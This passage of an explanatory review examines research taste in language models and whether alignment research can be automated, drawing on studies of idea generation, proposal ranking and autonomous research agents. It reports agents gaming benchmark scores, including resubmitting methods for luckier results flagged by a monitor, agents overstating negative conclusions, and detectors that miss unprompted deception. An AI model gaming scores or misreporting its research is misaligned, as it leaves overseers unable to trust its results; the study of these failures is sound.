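Agents and people in IdeaTaste may have read different things. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave models a narrower starting point. They took 11,683 papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified the four to eight earlier studies that most directly shaped it, leaving out any the paper could have done without. Each of nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed one new idea.

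GPT-5.4-mini then gave each human and model idea one label for why the study is needed (its opportunity pattern) and another for what it contributes (its method paradigm). The tables show how DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas were distributed across the labels.

| Opportunity pattern | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Separate literatures or methods need connecting | 52.2% |
| Explanation gap | Nobody knows why something happens | 26.2% |
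| Failure or risk | Existing methods break or cause harm | 9.5% |
| Evidence gap | Good measurements or comparisons are missing | 4.7% |
| Puzzle | Findings conflict | 3.3% |
| Scope mismatch | Earlier work assumed too much | 2.6% |
| Resource bottleneck | Cost, data or time holds up progress | 1.6% |

| Method paradigm | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact or system | Builds a tool, device or material | 33.1% |
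| Empirical mapping | Measures or compares things systematically | 22.8% |
| Synthesis | Unifies separate ideas | 22.5% |
| Robustification | Makes a method fail less often | 8.3% |
| Scope extension | Makes earlier work apply more widely | 6.7% |
| Optimisation | Searches for a better or cheaper solution | 4.6% |
| Formal derivation | Supplies a theory or proof | 1.9% |

Bridges made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the nine models' ideas. Synthesis made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models'. Chen and colleagues also calculate the total variation distance, the share of a model's ideas that would need a different label to match the human distribution. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash's opportunity patterns, this distance is 0.400. The model's excess of bridges is 52.2 − 12.1 = 40.1 percentage points, which accounts for the whole distance. For the other eight models,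 the excess of bridges also matches the distance to within about a point.

The models also resemble each other. In a separate analysis of ideas from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-8B, "integrate" was the main action in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ideas. "Replace" was the main action in 0.9% of the models' ideas and 9.1% of the human ideas. Given the same earlier studies, the two models produced ideas that were more similar to each other than either was to the human idea.

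Neither extended reasoning nor more detail about the papers reduced the share of bridges. Extended reasoning raised it from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models also produced more bridges when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts.

The task itself probably explains some of the habit. Giving a model six abstracts and asking for one idea invites it to combine them, and the original instructions also described the model as skilled at synthesising ideas. More neutral wording lowered Qwen3-8B's bridges from 5,807 to 5,247 but raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 6,094 to 6,368. The neutral prompt still supplied the same short list of abstracts and asked for one idea, whereas human authors never started from such a list. The habit also depends partly on the field, as the share of bridges was much lower for the *Nature Communications*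 papers (24% to 54%) than for the machine-learning ones (59% to 82%).

Two of the researchers checked 150 of GPT-5.4-mini's labels and agreed closely with them, but they could see its answers while judging, which is another weakness.

### Choosing a project's next step

Trehan and Chopra ask models to choose between two next steps for a project, given its goal and results so far. In one example, researchers have trained an AI agent to search biomedical papers. The model chooses between giving the agent tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations, and letting human experts approve and redirect its decisions. The researchers recommended the tools in their paper. The other option came from the future plans in a similar paper, after a model had checked that it was a distinct and plausible next step.

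The 80 pairs come from 19 papers. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors most often, choosing their direction in both orders on 67.5% of pairs. The models often disagreed with the authors on the same pairs. On 24 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative in both orders, and on three of those, all eight did.

In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in wording and meaning to the project description. Always picking the closer option would therefore have matched the authors' choice 80% of the time, more often than any model did. When models disagreed with the authors, they often chose to test a method at larger scale or in new settings. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, classed one team's plan to build its method into existing software as engineering and chose instead to test how well the method generalised.

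Trehan and Chopra decline to call any of this high or low taste. They report agreement with the authors instead of accuracy, because the alternatives are real plans from related papers and could be better than the authors' own. Their small human trial supports this caution, since all five volunteers who answered one pair chose the alternative.

A further check makes the departures look less like independent judgement. For cases in which a model had chosen the alternative both times, the researchers asked seven of the models which direction the authors would choose. A model that understood the authors' preference but disagreed with it should have switched. The models kept the alternative in 73% of cases and switched to the authors' direction in both orders in 7%. Either they misjudged what the authors wanted, or they answered both questions in the same way.

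### Whether departing from human choices is a fault

Scoring a model by its agreement with human choices treats departures as mistakes, even though a good idea may be one that nobody has pursued because it crosses two fields or is out of fashion. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison counts a weak paper as much as a strong one, and that low matching does not by itself mean low quality. But they conclude from blind reviews of 96 proposals and 96 human papers that the agents' low matching reflects a deficit in taste.

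The reviews support that conclusion only weakly. The 48 proposals that matched a human paper averaged 39 out of 100 overall, and the 48 that matched none averaged 38. Expected success differed more, at 54 for matched proposals and 47 for unmatched ones, but that gap is less than a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale. Human papers scored about the same whether or not a proposal matched them. The comparison between models points the opposite way, since the three that matched the fewest human ideas (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, K2 Horizon and Qwen3.8-27B) received the three highest overall ratings.

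The reviews weren't fully blind in practice either. Reviewers labelled the proposals AI-generated 86% of the time and the human papers 39% of the time, so a low opinion of AI ideas could have affected the scores. Expected success is also a forecast by experts, and in an earlier study the ratings of model-written ideas changed a good deal when researchers carried them out.

Still, departing from the directions researchers chose is not a sign of quality. Suppose a field has 1,000 possible directions, of which 100 are good, and its researchers pursue 200, including 60 of the good ones. Then 30% of the pursued directions are good, but only 5% of the others. A proposal outside the human record is usually weaker, even though researchers missed 40 of the 100 good directions. Matching the human record is therefore a reasonable rough measure for a large set of proposals but a poor way to judge a single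 one. A model rewarded for matching would also learn to avoid those 40 directions. Rewarding expected citations, as in training the idea generator described earlier, could have a similar effect.

Some researchers want AI to depart from human choices on purpose. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), systems that simulate where human scientists are likely to look, and then search elsewhere, have found possibilities that people would otherwise have left unexplored for a long time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) turns this into a method that looks for combinations of ideas that make sense together but that existing authors are unlikely to think of, after learning to estimate both. Its proposals draw on a much wider range of concepts than those of ordinary frontier models, and they stay competitive when rated by people or carried out. These results show only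 that unusual ideas need not be worse.

Ordinary models don't depart from human choices in this way. When models from different companies propose the same kind of bridge from the same papers, their ideas cluster together. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* warns of a related narrowing, since much of science now relies on similar AI systems.

That narrowness is a problem whether or not human choices are the right standard, because choosing among many ideas helps only if their values differ. If the values of any two ideas have a correlation of 0.5 because they share an approach, the best of 100 is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 if they are unrelated. A perfect judge choosing among those 100 related ideas would do about as well as one choosing among 16 unrelated ideas. Assigning topics helps. In machine-learning systems, K2 Horizon's proposals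 came within a point of the human papers' diversity of ideas once its agents were assigned topics and could see each other's work.

*The Alien Space of Science* suggests that the strongest test would be whether the neglected directions later become productive. IdeaTaste could supply part of this test, because its unmatched 2026 proposals can be compared with later papers. A proposal that resembles a successful paper from 2028 would have been early, while one that nobody had taken up would remain unjudged until someone ran the experiment.

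## How poor judgement makes an alignment research assistant useless or misleading

Experiments often don't settle the question in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A test can count how often a model obeys harmful requests, but it can't reliably show whether a model is deceiving its testers or how a system that nobody has built yet will behave. Researchers working on those questions have to judge which evidence matters, and an AI assistant that helps them needs some research taste too.

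### Questions without a score

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people check it. The examples below are from alignment.

| Kind of work | Example | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | Training a model to flatter users less | A benchmark score |
| Ordinary empirical science | Explaining why a training method reduces flattery | Further experiments |
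| Conceptual research | Deciding whether the evidence shows that a future system will be safe | Thinking and arguing |

Carlsmith believes people have a good record of judging empirical science but a weak record of judging conceptual research. He compares conceptual research to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements rarely end.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. One is deciding which research directions deserve time and money. Another is deciding what to conclude from a test about a property that researchers care about but can't measure directly.

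Other sciences make such mistakes and recover from them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't count on the same correction, because the decisive test would be to release a dangerous model and see what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contrasts this with building AI that makes money, which a developer can test on a virtual trading account and then on a real one, so the risk rises gradually.

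### A useless assistant

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model that is honest in tests would also be honest in use. The team's AI assistant writes 40 proposals and ranks them, and the team can afford to run two. If the ranking is no better than chance, the top two will, on average, be no better than the rest. To choose better, the team has to read all 40. The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE spent about ten minutes on each. At that pace, one reader would need nearly seven hours for 40 proposals and about 67 hours for 400.

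The assistant's ideas may still be useful, but its ranking saves no work. The team could test the ranking by comparing the assistant's choices with its own on 30 pairs of proposals, and trust it only if they match on at least 20. An assistant that guessed would pass about 5% of the time, and one that matched the team on 77% of pairs, the human agreement rate on TASTE, would fail about 6% of the time.

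### A misleading assistant

Now suppose the assistant consistently prefers proposals that have a clear measure of success and will probably work. It recommends building a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, trained on examples in which someone has told the model to lie. Accuracy rises from 80% to 97% over six months, and each improvement leads to another study. But the detector has learned to recognise the instruction to lie, so it would miss a model that deceives people on its own initiative. The assistant had ranked a proposal to test for that kind of deception near the bottom, because nobody knew how to measure success.

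An assistant that almost never puts a proposal about unprompted deception first can be worse than a random ranking. If a quarter of the proposals deal with unprompted deception, a random ranking puts one of them first a quarter of the time. Asking the assistant for more proposals won't help, because a larger search also finds more proposals that it overrates. Models showed a similar bias on TASTE, where they favoured the proposal that most directly answered the question.

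The team could also become far too confident that the model is honest. Suppose it starts with a 20% estimate that the model is deceptive, and a study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the model is honest and 30% of the time if it isn't. One reassuring study lowers the estimate to about 8%. Ten would lower it to about 0.0004% if they were independent, but if all ten rely on the same detector and succeed or fail together, the estimate should stay at about 8%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this overconfidence can arise even when every paper is correct, because papers by copies of one model share training data, methods and assumptions.

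They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder for people to spot than errors in human work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes will be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have more papers to read and less time for each.

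### Agents with a question but no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

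They rejected both, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and run hundreds of experiments, so the engineering was not the problem. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. The original authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

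The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent dropped six approaches after small tests, all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work, although it still had more than 100 hours left. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. Anyone who believed the paper might have given up on a line of research that the agent had barely tested.

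A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not change course. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review programs. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising poor research than at avoiding it. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

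Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. They have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan to test more models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

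### Agents with a score

Agents running on the same model, Opus 4.8, did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows program. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the resulting score to choose its next attempt.

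The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. For example, raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 of three gaps scores 0.2, the cube root of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

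For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every failure, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, though, their gains did not generalise. They had raised the score without fixing the problem, much like the team with the lie detector.

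Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say the comparison favours the agents, whose result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

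In another experiment, 30 runs started from a researcher's idea and 30 from the agents' own, and the two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This conclusion applies only to the choice of method, because people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules for every run.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Opus 4.8 itself confirmed the flagged cases, so the count may leave out cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

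### When testing can replace taste

People chose the question in both studies, so that alone doesn't explain why only one succeeded. The difference is more likely due to the scores that Chen and colleagues gave their agents after every attempt, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves whether an approach was promising. The agents also ran on different software, and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference is harder than improving on an untrained model.

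Taste matters less when tests are quick and reliable, because an agent can try everything and keep what works. At 30 minutes each, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one GPU. At a week each, they would take almost three years, and the agent would need to know which few to try. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in research on failures that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. They suggest training models to forecast which methods will work, the ability that the tests of experimental prediction measure.

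Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. An agent working on them has no score to optimise and must rely on its own judgement. On TASTE, even the best model's judgement was barely better than chance.

### Who sets the priorities

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI says that people remain in charge of setting research priorities, choosing which proposals and findings to follow up, and deciding whether to expand, halt or release systems.

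OpenAI's usage data are consistent with this. Its research staff use about three agent-workdays for each human workday, but high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the agents' output. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The planning figure is weak evidence of how much the agents influence research, though, because OpenAI measures output in tokens, so a one-sentence recommendation to drop a project counts for far less than thousands of lines of code.

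Chen and colleagues propose a similar division for alignment. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine the best ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect people's role to shrink as agents improve. Agents would propose research directions and even the measures of success, while people would act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. Then a flaw in a measure that an agent invented would affect every later study that used it.

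### Whether to automate alignment research early

In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, proposed building an automated alignment researcher and using it to help align more capable systems. The main reason to do this early is that safety will fall behind if AI makes AI development much faster while safety work still depends on a small number of people.

Carlsmith adds that an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Anyone who could build the superintelligence without AI help could therefore build the researcher first and finish faster. He thinks checking the research is a serious obstacle, especially for conceptual work. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to test ways of checking the rest, such as splitting a hard judgement into smaller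 ones.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) says the obstacle is the people asking. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other. He argues that someone who can't recognise good alignment research can't train or prompt an assistant to produce it, and won't notice when it fails, so they can't fix the problem by trial and error. According to *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Wentworth later argued that catastrophe would typically come from plausible but worthless AI output, or "slop", rather than from AI that secretly works against people.

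One reply, in a later review of Wentworth's post, is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The evidence supports this only in part. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found serious flaws and were confident in their verdicts, but they had spent months on the same questions. In TASTE, experienced researchers' agreement on proposals was clearly above chance only when they had discussed the proposals and were strongly confident in their scores. Wentworth advises people who want to outsource alignment research to get better at it themselves first, and he expects even partial expertise to help.

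Capability research is easier to check than safety research because developers can measure many improvements in a model's abilities directly. An AI agent could therefore make real progress on capabilities while its safety work stayed superficial. A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argues instead that an AI whose safety ideas only sound good should also have self-improvement ideas that only sound good, which would leave it too weak to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts part of this argument, since capability research also requires judgement, and companies have a strong incentive to solve the evaluation problems it shares with safety research.

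Bowkis and colleagues want agents to learn to do hard-to-check tasks reliably before anyone depends on their work. One way is to train agents on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to the hard-to-check task. But an agent trained this way learns what those tests measure, so its judgement is only as good as the tests.

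Assistants may not need much taste if people choose the questions and leave the rest to them. Chen and colleagues show that this can work when people also supply good measures of success. Without such measures, the assistant has to make judgements as it works. Even in a routine search for bad behaviour, it must choose what to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point out their important decisions so that people can review them, but doubt that better human review will be enough.
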